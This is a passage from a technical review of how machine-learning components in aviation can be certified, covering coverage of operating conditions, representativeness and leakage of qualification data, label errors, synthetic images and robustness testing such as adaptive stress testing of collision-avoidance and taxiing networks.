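Finally, a program checks which cells the scenarios cover. One scenario is enough to cover a cell, and Stefani and colleagues require every remaining cell to be covered. The program lists the uncovered cells, and engineers turn these into new scenarios and repeat the check.

The team demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system with five variables: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice to the pilot.

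| Stage | Cells | Cells reached by existing data |
|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed and previous advice reduced to one bin each | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Unreachable and harmless encounters removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The last reduction uses the aircraft's maximum climb and descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53.3 feet per second. A near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. With *τ* seconds left, only encounters with a vertical gap of at most 100 + 53.3*τ* feet can become dangerous, so at ten seconds the method drops every encounter with a gap above 633 feet. It also drops encounters in which the aircraft is moving away from the other's altitude.

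The database's 1.97 million rows covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant cells. This shows that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage. It is not a criticism of the scenarios, which were not designed for coverage.

Stefani and colleagues report that the physical constraints cut the space by about 60% and preserve all safety-relevant combinations. The constraints preserve them all only if the intruder flies level, as it does in their scenarios. If the aircraft is 300 feet below the intruder and descends at 500 feet per minute while the intruder descends at 1,500, the method would discard the encounter because it treats the lower aircraft as moving away, although the gap would close in 18 seconds. The listed ODD includes climbing and descending intruders, so a complete check would have to restore the intruder's vertical speed as a variable and rework the constraints.

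The paper lists other limits of the method. A cell counts as covered once someone has tested there, even if the network gave the wrong answer. Treating all cells equally can waste effort on very unlikely conditions. The method does not handle categories without a natural order, and nobody has yet demonstrated it on an ODD with many parameters.

Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests because it requires every combination of bins only for each pair of parameters, not for all twelve together. The twelve parameters form 66 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 1,056 in total. Each test covers 66 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can be enough.

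A pairwise test set can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, because thirty tests include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of any three parameters. This matters in collision avoidance. Two aircraft that are 500 feet apart vertically, closing that gap at 3,000 feet per minute and ten seconds from passing are about to collide. A pairwise set could combine the 500 feet with the ten seconds only in level flight, and cover the other two pairs in similarly harmless encounters, so that it never tests the collision. Covering every three-way combination would mean including 14,080 combinations instead of 1,056, which is still far fewer than 16.8 million.

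### Edges, corners and singular points

Testers of conventional software pay special attention to limits, such as 30 and 450 knots in the airspeed check. Kaakai and colleagues define similar points for an ODD. In an edge case, exactly one parameter is at its minimum or maximum. They define a corner case as having at least one such value, but their examples have two. For the take-off network, Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case, and Mach 0.4 at sea level is a corner case. The component containing the network must also handle lower altitudes, so Mach 0.1 at sea level is an ordinary input for it.

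Some corners are infeasible because they combine values that are allowed individually but not together. In the runway ODD, one example is 30 degrees of roll at 280 metres. A tester should expect the component to reject this combination, but at a feasible corner the network has to give the right answer.

Twelve parameters have 2¹² = 4,096 corners (combinations of minimum and maximum values), few enough to test them all. But if each parameter's range is divided into four bins, 99.98% of the bin combinations have at least one parameter in its lowest or highest bin. A network also has no programmed limit at which its behaviour changes, so it can fail in the middle of a range as easily as at the end.

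The ranges often contain singular points, where the correct output jumps or a quantity stops making sense. If another aircraft is at almost exactly the same altitude, a difference of a few feet can decide whether the right advice is to climb or descend. A compass heading jumps from 359 to 0 degrees although the aircraft has barely turned. VerticalCAS has altitude bins of 30 feet, so a test at 25 feet covers the bin that starts at zero without coming close to the jump at zero. Engineers have to identify these points from their knowledge of the task and add tests there.

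### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to counting covered cells is that tests can cover every listed parameter while an unlisted one causes a failure. Suppose that tests reach all 16.8 million cells, but every image shows a dry runway. In service, low sun reflects off a wet runway and the network fails to detect the runway. If surface moisture had been a thirteenth parameter with four bins, the same tests would have covered only 25% of the cells. If nobody knew that moisture mattered, the failure would not violate Correctness as defined.

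Werner and colleagues treat unlisted attributes as having no effect on the system, but require developers to validate that assumption. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that appear to belong to the ODD only because its description lacks a parameter. Their own take-off example leaves out aircraft weight. The speed limit depends on weight because heavy aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off.

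Hazard analysis can find some missing parameters by working backwards from harm. Engineers start with an event such as a missed runway and ask what could cause it. They may identify reflections as a cause, and then moisture as a cause of the reflections. The result depends on which causes they can imagine. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* acknowledges that it is hard to prove that such an analysis has found every failure condition.

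Developers can also ask more people. Werner and colleagues recommend going through the scenarios layer by layer, consulting existing standards and having specialists review the list. This adds conditions that the development team doesn't know about but someone else does, which seems the least that "all known" should require. But pilots know what makes a runway hard for people to see, and a network may rely on something no pilot would mention, such as the colour of the grass beside the runway. Daw and Holloway cite a case study of an automated detection system in which work on the Overarching Properties exposed difficulties in specifying the ODD that other approaches had left implicit.

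Test failures can reveal parameters that experts missed. If a network passes some tests in a narrow cell and fails others, the images probably differ in some way that the list of parameters does not capture. An engineer who compares them may notice that the failures all show wet runways, and can add moisture to the ODD. This comparison requires several tests per cell, but Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered after one, so reaching full coverage with the fewest tests is a poor way to discover missing parameters. Failures in service can also reveal them, with much worse consequences, and the condition is then known and belongs in the record.

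None of these methods can show that the list is complete. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* says that operating conditions will probably be unbounded in most practical cases, and its approach relies on other parts of the aircraft to catch some of the network's errors. This works only if those parts do not share the network's weaknesses. For example, three cameras feeding copies of the same network may all miss the same wet runway.

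## How is qualification data shown to be representative?

A list of operating conditions specifies which conditions the qualification data should cover, but not in what proportions. If a tenth of landings happen at night, a developer could make a tenth of the test images night images, to match actual use, or half of them, to learn more about how the network performs at night. Certification needs evidence of both overall performance in actual use and performance in each condition, and a single unweighted sample is poor at supplying both.

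### Frequencies and coverage

EASA (2024) defines representativeness and completeness in its slides on MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project that supports its guidance. A data set is representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the intended application, and complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD.

Suppose a runway network is wrong on 0.1% of day images and 2% of night images, and a tenth of landings are at night. A random sample of 2,000 landings contains about 200 at night and produces about four night errors. An even mix of 1,000 day and 1,000 night images produces about 20, which gives engineers more failures to study and a more precise estimate of the night error rate. But the overall error rate in the even mix is 1.05%, while the rate in service would be 0.29%.

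The remedy is stratified testing. The developer divides the conditions into groups called strata, tests each one with enough data, and then weights the results by the operational profile, which records how often each condition occurs in use. If *w*ₖ is the share of use that falls in stratum *k*, and *e*ₖ is the error rate measured there, then

error = Σ *w*ₖ*e*ₖ.

If a tenth of landings are at night, the expected error rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. For a cargo airline with seven tenths of its landings at night, it is 1.43%. The network and the tests are the same, but the rate is almost five times as high, so an authority that accepts an overall error rate also has to know which operations it was calculated for.

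Weights cannot correct for a stratum with no images, because it has no measured error rate to multiply. The images within each stratum must also be typical of it. If every night image shows a brightly lit airport under a full moon, the night stratum does not represent night landings in general. Setting the weights requires data on how often each condition occurs. Airline schedules give the share of landings at night and weather records give the share in rain, but probably nobody records how often the camera lens is dirty.

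The project's final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), acknowledges this difficulty. Estimating either property objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question. The consortium considers a trade-off between the two properties unavoidable, because developers must amplify rare cases for a network to model them correctly. It recommends using the ODD to set out the expected balance, so developers can justify their data against it.

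*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) shows how much the choice of sample can change a score. It uses the example of a network that detects scratches on metal parts in a factory where 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red.

| Accuracy on red parts | Accuracy on blue parts | Score on a random sample | Score with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 33% | 52.5% |
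| 5% | 85% | 69% | 45% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A network that misjudges nearly every red part still scores 69% on the random sample. That figure is a correct estimate for the factory's whole output, but it would mislead a customer who buys only red parts. A test report therefore needs to give the error rate in each stratum and explain how the developer chose the samples.

### The AMLAS data argument

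*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, explains how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The top claim about data is that the sets used for development and verification are sufficient. This is supported by the claims that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe network possible and that the data meet those requirements.

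The requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For a runway camera, a relevance requirement might specify images taken from the height and angle at which the camera will be mounted. Completeness would require images in all the listed light conditions, and accuracy would set how precisely people must mark the runway's corners. Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients.

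The evidence consists mainly of documents. A justification report, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis, explains why the requirements are sufficient. A data generation log records where the data came from and what the developers decided while collecting and processing them. For example, a team may film roads from an experimental version of a car and assume that its different handling does not affect the video. A reviewer can dispute this assumption if the log states it.

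Validation results then show how far the data meet the requirements. To check completeness, Hawkins and colleagues count combinations, as Stefani and colleagues do for collision avoidance. A network that reads 43 kinds of road sign, at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction has 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations to cover. The count might show that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but the developer has to explain why each gap is harmless.

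This gives a reviewer judging premise B2 much more to examine than a general impression of the data. But AMLAS sets no numerical thresholds for the four properties, so the reviewer still decides what is enough.

AMLAS also calls for the verification team to look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and to concentrate on difficult conditions within the operating domain. This is good for finding faults, but the resulting data are deliberately unrepresentative, so the raw score will probably be worse than performance in service. Reweighting the results may not correct this, because if testers choose 50 difficult scenes by hand, nobody knows what share of actual use each scene represents.

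### What MLEAP tried

AMLAS leaves open how to measure completeness and representativeness. MLEAP, an EU-funded project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024, looked for methods that applicants could use. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. They discussed more than 80 methods for assessing data and selected about 20 to test, first on simple data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones (ACAS Xu), and finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The table gives the main results EASA presented.

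| Method | Idea | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Compress many measurements into a few and plot the samples | Showed patterns and imbalance, but experts had to interpret the plots |
| Coverage graphs | List combinations that have too few samples | Useful for completeness with a few categorical parameters; results depend on the chosen minimum |
| Entropy | Compare how much information the images of each class contain | A coarse first check; a class may differ only because it is harder |
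| Speech embeddings | Compare recordings by the numbers a network assigns to them | None of the four types tested captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, a software suite | Flag near-copies, outliers and wrong labels | Useful for classification, but needs a mature model and human checking |
| Neuron coverage | Record which neurons the data activate | Extra images made by altering existing ones changed little |
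| Feature space characterisation | Check how evenly samples fill each class and where the network hesitates | Found a clear boundary region for handwritten digits but not for dents |

The ACAS Xu data are complete because the network's task is to reproduce a set of tables, and the data are the entries in those tables. The plot nevertheless showed that the data were heavily skewed towards sharp manoeuvres, and the team asked whether they were representative. Full coverage of the tables does not show how often drones meet each situation.

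Adding altered copies of the aircraft photographs made the plotted points denser but reduced the area they covered. The team interpreted the higher density as a gain in completeness and the smaller area as a loss of representativeness. The project's own definitions seem to support the opposite reading at least as well, since area resembles coverage, which is completeness, and density resembles frequency, which is representativeness. The plot is therefore weak evidence for certification, because experts can read it in opposite ways.

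A simple count showed that the photographs the team checked with Cleanlab included 522 test images of dents but only three of lightning strikes. The system was meant to detect damage with more than 95% accuracy. Accuracy on three images can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so three are too few to show whether the system meets that target for lightning strikes.

In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call the results encouraging overall but say that all the methods remain "fuzzy" and require rigorous expert analysis. No method could isolate the factors that affect completeness and representativeness, partly because most were designed for other purposes. The summary recommends relying on both the ODD, to show what to collect before training, and the trained network's behaviour, to show where the data need improvement. The MLEAP Consortium warns that using the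 network this way must not compromise the independence of the test data. It also found little or no work on completeness and representativeness for high-dimensional data, such as the images that perception networks use.

### A defined distribution and random sampling

In their audit catalogue for machine learning, the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and Johannes Kepler University Linz have the developer define the population and draw random samples from it, instead of measuring how well already collected data resemble actual use. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) introduced the catalogue, which at first covered only supervised learning in low-criticality applications. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) then argued that any assessment of trustworthiness must include the statistical definition of the application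 domain.

Schweighofer and colleagues divide this definition into three parts:

1. how the inputs arise in practice, and in what context;
2. the technical conditions for recording them, such as camera settings;
3. a sampling strategy detailed enough for a third party to draw a comparable sample.

The sampling strategy defines the reference distribution. The developer also sets minimum performance requirements, based partly on a risk analysis, and tests statistically whether they are met on independent samples. In this scheme, test data are representative if the developer drew them independently and at random as the strategy prescribes. An auditor can check this more easily than judge how closely the data resemble operating conditions. The strategy can also prescribe strata, so random sampling doesn't have to yield only a few night images.

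Applying the definition still requires judgement, because people may read it differently. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and ask how an "average informed user" would understand the definition. This at least lets people settle its meaning before they see the test results.

A developer of a new aircraft system cannot draw a random sample from landings that have not happened yet. The developer could mount cameras on aircraft already in service and sample the recordings at random. That sample would represent those aircraft on their present routes, and extending the result to other routes would require another argument. Similarly, one of the typical mistakes the auditors list is to train and test a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when its owner intends to use it throughout Europe.

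The catalogue is also not public. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that other auditors therefore cannot use it directly. Without access, outsiders cannot compare its detailed criteria with what aviation needs.

### Why passing a statistical test is weak evidence

A developer who cannot sample from actual use can compare existing data with the operational profile. For a single parameter, a goodness-of-fit test compares the number of samples in each bin with the number the profile predicts. It then calculates the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the data followed the profile. The data fail the test if that probability is below a chosen limit, usually 5%.

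Suppose again that a tenth of landings are at night, and that a data set has 20 images, none taken at night. A random sample of 20 would have no night images with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so this data set passes the test. A set of a million records with 10.1% at night would fail, although the difference hardly matters. Developers can therefore make the test easier to pass by collecting less data.

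The problem is that a goodness-of-fit test starts by assuming that the data match, so the developer succeeds unless the evidence shows otherwise. Schweighofer and colleagues note that a statistical test leads to a meaningful decision only when it rejects its starting assumption, called the null hypothesis. In their performance tests, the null hypothesis is that the network is not good enough, so the developer needs evidence to reject it.

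If 12 independent parameters are each tested at the 5% level, perfectly representative data has a 46% chance of failing at least one test. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces false claims of good performance when a significant result supports the claim. In a test of representativeness, however, a significant result counts against the data, so the correction makes unrepresentative data more likely to pass.

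As with coverage, checking one parameter at a time can miss gaps in combinations. If 10% of landings are at night, 10% are on wet runways, and the two are unrelated, 1% are at night on a wet runway. A set of 2,000 images with 200 at night, 200 on wet runways and none with both matches the profile on each parameter, but it should contain about 20 images of wet runways at night.

A condition that occurs in one landing in 1,000 has a 13.5% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 2,000 landings, so a sample without it would still pass a test of representativeness at the 5% level. When the condition does appear, the sample will usually contain too few examples to measure how well the network handles it.

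A developer can also guarantee a pass by selecting data to match the target. If someone picks exactly 200 night images to reach the target, the data is certain to pass the test for that parameter, whether those images are typical or easy. A record of how the images were chosen is therefore better evidence than the test.

For images, developers can look beyond the listed parameters by comparing distributions in a learned feature space. A network converts each image into a few hundred numbers that describe its content. Comparing raw pixels would work poorly because, as the MLEAP Consortium notes, samples with very many dimensions can all end up at similar distances from one another. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *x* and *x*′ be images from the qualification data, *y* and *y*′ images from service, and *k* a score for how similar two images are. Then

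MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the two sets are alike, an image resembles images in the other set about as much as images in its own, and the result is close to zero. But if the features do not capture moisture, the result can also be close to zero when one set has only dry runways and the other has many wet ones. The method also needs images from service, which the developer of a new system may not have.

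Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets the largest acceptable difference and must then show that the true difference is smaller. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. For the share of night landings, the limit might be two percentage points either way. A set of 20 images could not pass. If exactly a tenth of the images show night, about 610 images would be enough at the usual 5% error limit.

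The acceptable difference can be chosen based on how much it would change the overall error. With the error rates above, moving one percentage point of landings from day to night raises the overall error by 0.019 percentage points. A two-point shift would raise it by 0.038 percentage points, and the authority can decide whether that matters. Equivalence testing covers only the parameters and combinations that someone thought to test, and it is of little use for very rare conditions. A data set that omits a condition found in 0.1% of landings is still well within a limit of two percentage points, so rare conditions need their own minimum number of samples.

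### Leakage from the development data

Even representative data can give a misleading score if the network has in effect seen them before. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain that test data stand in for the unknown distribution in use. They require the test data to be independent of the training data but follow the same distribution. A network that does well on such data should do about as well in service only if that distribution also matches actual use, and they suggest confirming the match with data gathered in service.

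Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the network during development. This happens easily with video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 70 metres per second and 30 frames per second, an aircraft moves about 2.3 metres between frames. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training, 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network that had memorised the training frames could score well without learning to find runways in general. The auditors list this among the typical mistakes they have found.

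Data from a shared site or subject can also leak information between the training and validation sets. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the first version of a pneumonia detector by Rajpurkar (2017), which used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A random split put images of the same patients in both sets, and the model used features of individual patients to make its predictions. Performance dropped in a later version that kept all of a patient's images in the same set.

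The equivalent for a neural network trained on runway images is to keep all images of a given runway in the same set. This is right if the aircraft may land at runways that were not in the training data, because the test must then include unfamiliar runways. If the approval covers only 50 named runways, images of those runways are representative, and the developer should split the data by flight or date instead.

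Some leaks are harder to notice. Developers may adjust the brightness of all images using an average that includes the test images. Or all the images with runways may come from one camera and those without from another, so the network learns to tell the cameras apart and would still score well on a test set from the same collection. Software can find near-copies (Cleanlab flagged 143 among 3,659 training photographs of dents), but it may miss two images of the same runway in different weather because they look so different. Recording each image's flight, place, date and camera is a better safeguard.

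People can also leak information. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data hidden from the developers, because developers can always find a network that gets one failed example right without fixing the general weakness. They recommend more independence between development and verification for more critical systems, with separate teams or even organisations. Hiding the data makes it harder to learn from failures, since images that developers have studied no longer count as qualification data.

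### Wrong labels

A test compares the network's answers with labels, so wrong labels distort the score even if the images are representative. Suppose a network decides whether a runway is present and is wrong on 0.1% of images, while 0.5% of the labels are wrong for unrelated reasons. The measured error is then about 0.6%, which makes the network look six times worse than it is. Label error rates of this size are realistic. Cleanlab flagged 120 labelling errors in a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, or 0.2%, which is twice the network's error rate in the example.

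An error is more dangerous when it appears in both the development and qualification data. If the reference positions in both are five metres too far to the left, the network learns the offset, and the test scores its wrong answers as correct. Surveying some of the runways with a different instrument could reveal the mistake, but collecting more data with the same equipment would not.

The way labellers reach agreement can also affect a model's measured errors. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists labelled images, first by majority vote and then by discussing the cases until they agreed. Using the labels from discussion reduced the same model's measured errors by 30%. To support label accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring several people to agree, having experts check a random subset, and using varied data sources.

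### Synthetic images

Developers can't always collect the rare cases that completeness requires. For example, repeatedly flying approaches in dangerous weather to photograph the runway would be too risky. A simulator can produce any number of such images with exact labels, because the runway's position is set in the simulation. But the images are evidence about real landings only if the network responds to them as it would to real images.

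Image filters that imitate operating conditions are among the simplest and least convincing substitutes for real data. Schweighofer and colleagues list their use as a typical mistake that left the real conditions out of both training and testing. A fog filter may reduce contrast evenly, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones and spreads the light from lamps, so a network that handles the filter can still fail in real fog.

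Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to record the simulator's settings, identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for safety. They add that the simulator may need its own approval, similar to the qualification of software tools under DO-178C.

Developers can produce this evidence by recreating real flights in the simulator and running the network on both versions of each scene. Equal error rates are not enough, because the network may fail on different scenes in each version. If it fails on 20 of 2,000 real images and 20 of the 2,000 simulated versions, but never on the same scene, the simulator gives the correct overall error rate without predicting any of the real failures. Developers would then have little reason to trust its results for a new condition, where the overall rate could be different.

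Developers need the simulator most for conditions where they have no real images to compare with the simulated ones. Agreement between real and simulated images in clear weather is weak evidence that simulated fog is realistic. A few hundred real fog images, even if too few to qualify the network, could show whether the simulated ones cause the same failures. For conditions with no real images, the case for using simulated ones depends on how well the simulator models the physics of light, weather and the camera.

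## What does a robustness test measure?

Once testers have qualification data, they can disturb the inputs and check whether the network still works. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC also warns that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee performance. According to Galibert and colleagues, EASA's guidance uses "robustness" only for adverse inputs and calls steady behaviour on ordinary inputs "stability", while ISO/IEC uses "robustness" for both. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which test produced it.

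| Test | Input | Measurement | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set disturbances | Images with added noise, blur or lighting changes at fixed strengths | Accuracy at each strength | The network tolerates those disturbances at those strengths |
| Worst-case search | Images with the most harmful small change a program can find | Share of images still classified correctly | The search found no small change that breaks those images |
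| Metamorphic test | Pairs of related inputs, without labels | How often the two outputs have the expected relation | The outputs are consistent, though they may be wrong |
| Semantic change | Images in which a generative model (a network that creates images) has varied the scene | How often the output meets a written requirement | The requirement holds for the generated variations |
| Adaptive stress test | A simulator whose disturbances a program controls | The likeliest failure found | The search found no failure, or only very unlikely ones, in that simulator |
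| Rejection test | Off-nominal inputs mixed with valid ones | Share of each that the component rejects | The component recognises those kinds of bad input |

### Set, worst-case and random disturbances

ImageNet-C is a widely used test with set disturbances. As *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes it, it applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths, to a large collection of labelled photographs. For *n* images *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, a network *N* and a disturbance *T*, the accuracy under perturbation is

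accuracy(*T*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*N*(*T*(*x*ᵢ)) = *y*ᵢ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Averaging over the strengths can hide which network is better within the ODD. Suppose network A scores 99, 98, 97, 60 and 40% at the five strengths of fog, and network B scores 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70%. B has the better average, 80% against 78.8%, but A is much better if the ODD excludes the two thickest fogs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that rankings of real networks change with the strength of a disturbance, including contrast changes of the kind used in ImageNet-C. The strengths also have no physical unit, so someone has to work out which one corresponds to, say, 2,000 metres of visibility.

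Developers who start from a large pretrained network should test that network too. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six such networks from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image edits, such as compression and brightness changes. They found that the networks were generally not robust, and they could use their robustness measures to predict how much performance would drop in later tasks.

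A worst-case search looks for the most harmful change within a distance ε of each image:

worst-case accuracy(ε) = (1/*n*) Σ min 1[*N*(*x*ᵢ + Δ) = *y*ᵢ], with the minimum over all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.

The usual search program calculates how each pixel affects the error, moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats this while keeping the change within the allowed limit ε. It may miss a harmful change, so the test can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. For small networks, formal verification can determine whether a harmful change within ε exists for a given image.

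Testers can also draw Δ at random from a stated distribution and measure the probability of failure:

failure probability = (1/*n*) Σ Pr[*N*(*x*ᵢ + Δ) ≠ *y*ᵢ].

A network can do very well on this measure but very badly in the worst case. For example, a toy classifier might take images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It subtracts the total brightness of the right half from that of the left half and answers "runway" if the result is above zero. Suppose every test image shows a runway and has a result of 10, and each pixel may change by at most 0.01.

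- If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel out. The result has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so it would have to fall by ten standard deviations to change the answer. The probability is below 10⁻²¹.
- If every left pixel goes down by 0.01 and every right pixel goes up by 0.01, the result falls by 100, to −90. The worst-case accuracy is zero.

A change like the second case can occur without an attacker. A faint shadow that darkens only the left half of the image by 0.01 lowers the result by 50, which also changes the answer. Brightening the whole image equally does not change the result, so this classifier would pass a random noise test and a brightness test but fail when a cloud casts such a shadow. Real disturbances tend to affect many neighbouring pixels in the same way, so independent noise is a poor substitute for them.

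### Checking answers without labels

Labels are expensive, and for recorded flights there may be no exact record of the aircraft's position. Metamorphic tests avoid the problem by checking a relation between two outputs. If *f*(*x*) is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, positive to the right, then mirroring the image should reverse the sign:

|*f*(mirror(*x*)) + *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ.

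Suppose the network returns 8 metres for an image and −5 for its mirror image. The sum should be zero but is 3, so at least one of the answers is wrong by 1.5 metres or more, and the tester knows this without knowing the true position. If the true position is 8 metres and the network returns 3 and −3, it passes the test although both answers are wrong by 5 metres, and a network that always returned zero would pass every time.

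A metamorphic relation also has to hold in the real task. Mirroring a runway image reverses the painted runway number and moves the approach-slope lights, which are usually on the left, to the other side. Such a runway may never appear in service, so a failure on it may not matter. Metamorphic tests can find a network's errors on large amounts of unlabelled data with little effort, but a developer still needs some labelled data to show that the network's answers are right.

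### Searching a simulator for likely failures

A single wrong answer often does no harm, because the aircraft receives a new image a moment later. Adaptive stress testing looks for sequences of disturbances that end in an accident. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it to test FAA prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

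Almost any system fails if the simulated pilots behave strangely enough, so the search looks for the most probable path to failure. If *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability of disturbance *x*ₜ when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ, the aim is to

maximise ∏ *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the last state is a failure.

A learning program chooses the disturbances and improves by trial and error. It receives log *p* at each step, plus a bonus if the run ends in a near collision or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed if it does not. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a near collision caused by one event with a probability of 0.005 scores higher than one that needs two events with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. The program does not need access to the internals of the system under test.

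Lee and colleagues also ran the new system beside TCAS, its predecessor, and searched for encounters in which only the new one failed. This kind of comparison is useful for certification when an accepted system already does the same job. Researchers still use the method, for example on ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). But *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that stress tests cannot guarantee that a system is safe, since they do not necessarily cover every scenario.

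In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the idea to a network that steers a simulated light aircraft along a taxiway. The network receives one camera image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. In 400 ordinary runs from random starting positions, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre. Julian and colleagues then used a verification tool to calculate the small change to each image that would move the rudder most, and had the search choose the direction of the push at each step. When each pixel could change by up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure. At 0.028, the changes pushed the aircraft more than ten metres off the centreline in 26 steps, and at 0.04 in 11.

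The likelihood of these failures depends on the assumed disturbance model. Julian and colleagues assumed that the size of the change follows a normal distribution, and the likelihoods they report imply a standard deviation of 0.01. The 11-step failure needs a four-sigma disturbance eleven times in a row, which under their model is about 10⁻³⁸ times as likely as eleven undisturbed images. But the model treats the images as independent. If a single cause such as a smeared lens produced all eleven disturbances, the unlikely event would have to happen only once, and the ratio would be nearer 1 in 3,000. An authority should therefore question the disturbance model at least as closely as the search result.

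The search may also miss the most likely failure. With a limit of 0.035 and two possible disturbances per step, it found a 21-step path to failure. When it could choose from six disturbances, including the same two, it returned a much less likely 46-step path, although the 21-step path was still available.

Other searches vary the scene instead of the pixels. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a team at Berkeley varied six parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation, to find conditions in which a Boeing taxiing network failed. Boeing did not tell the team which images it had used for training. The testers therefore had the kind of independence a certification test needs, because they did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

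A failure in simulation may also come from a flaw in the simulator rather than in the network. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares three simulators and treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all of them. This removes false alarms, but it would also discard a real defect if only one simulator rendered wet runways well enough to trigger it. For certification, investigating failures that occur in only one simulator seems safer than discarding them.

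### Do artificial disturbances predict real ones?

In 2020, image classifiers' robustness to artificial changes seemed mostly not to carry over to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, simulated fog and worst-case changes. Others used unmodified photographs collected differently from those in the original test set.

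More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed this effect. They fitted a curve β that predicts a standard network's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the original test set, and defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on original test set).

If β predicts 70% for a network and it scores 72%, its effective robustness is two percentage points. On a newly collected copy of the original test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05, practically none, with robustness to worst-case changes. Most training methods meant to improve robustness did not help with natural changes. Training on much more data sometimes did, but the best such network only reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6% to 7.5%.

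The CLIP models introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) handled natural changes better than earlier networks, narrowing the accuracy gap between original and natural test sets by up to 75%. But this improvement does not show that artificial tests have become better predictors of performance on natural changes.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) answer the title question with a qualified yes. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using both images with 15 kinds of artificial disturbance and real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

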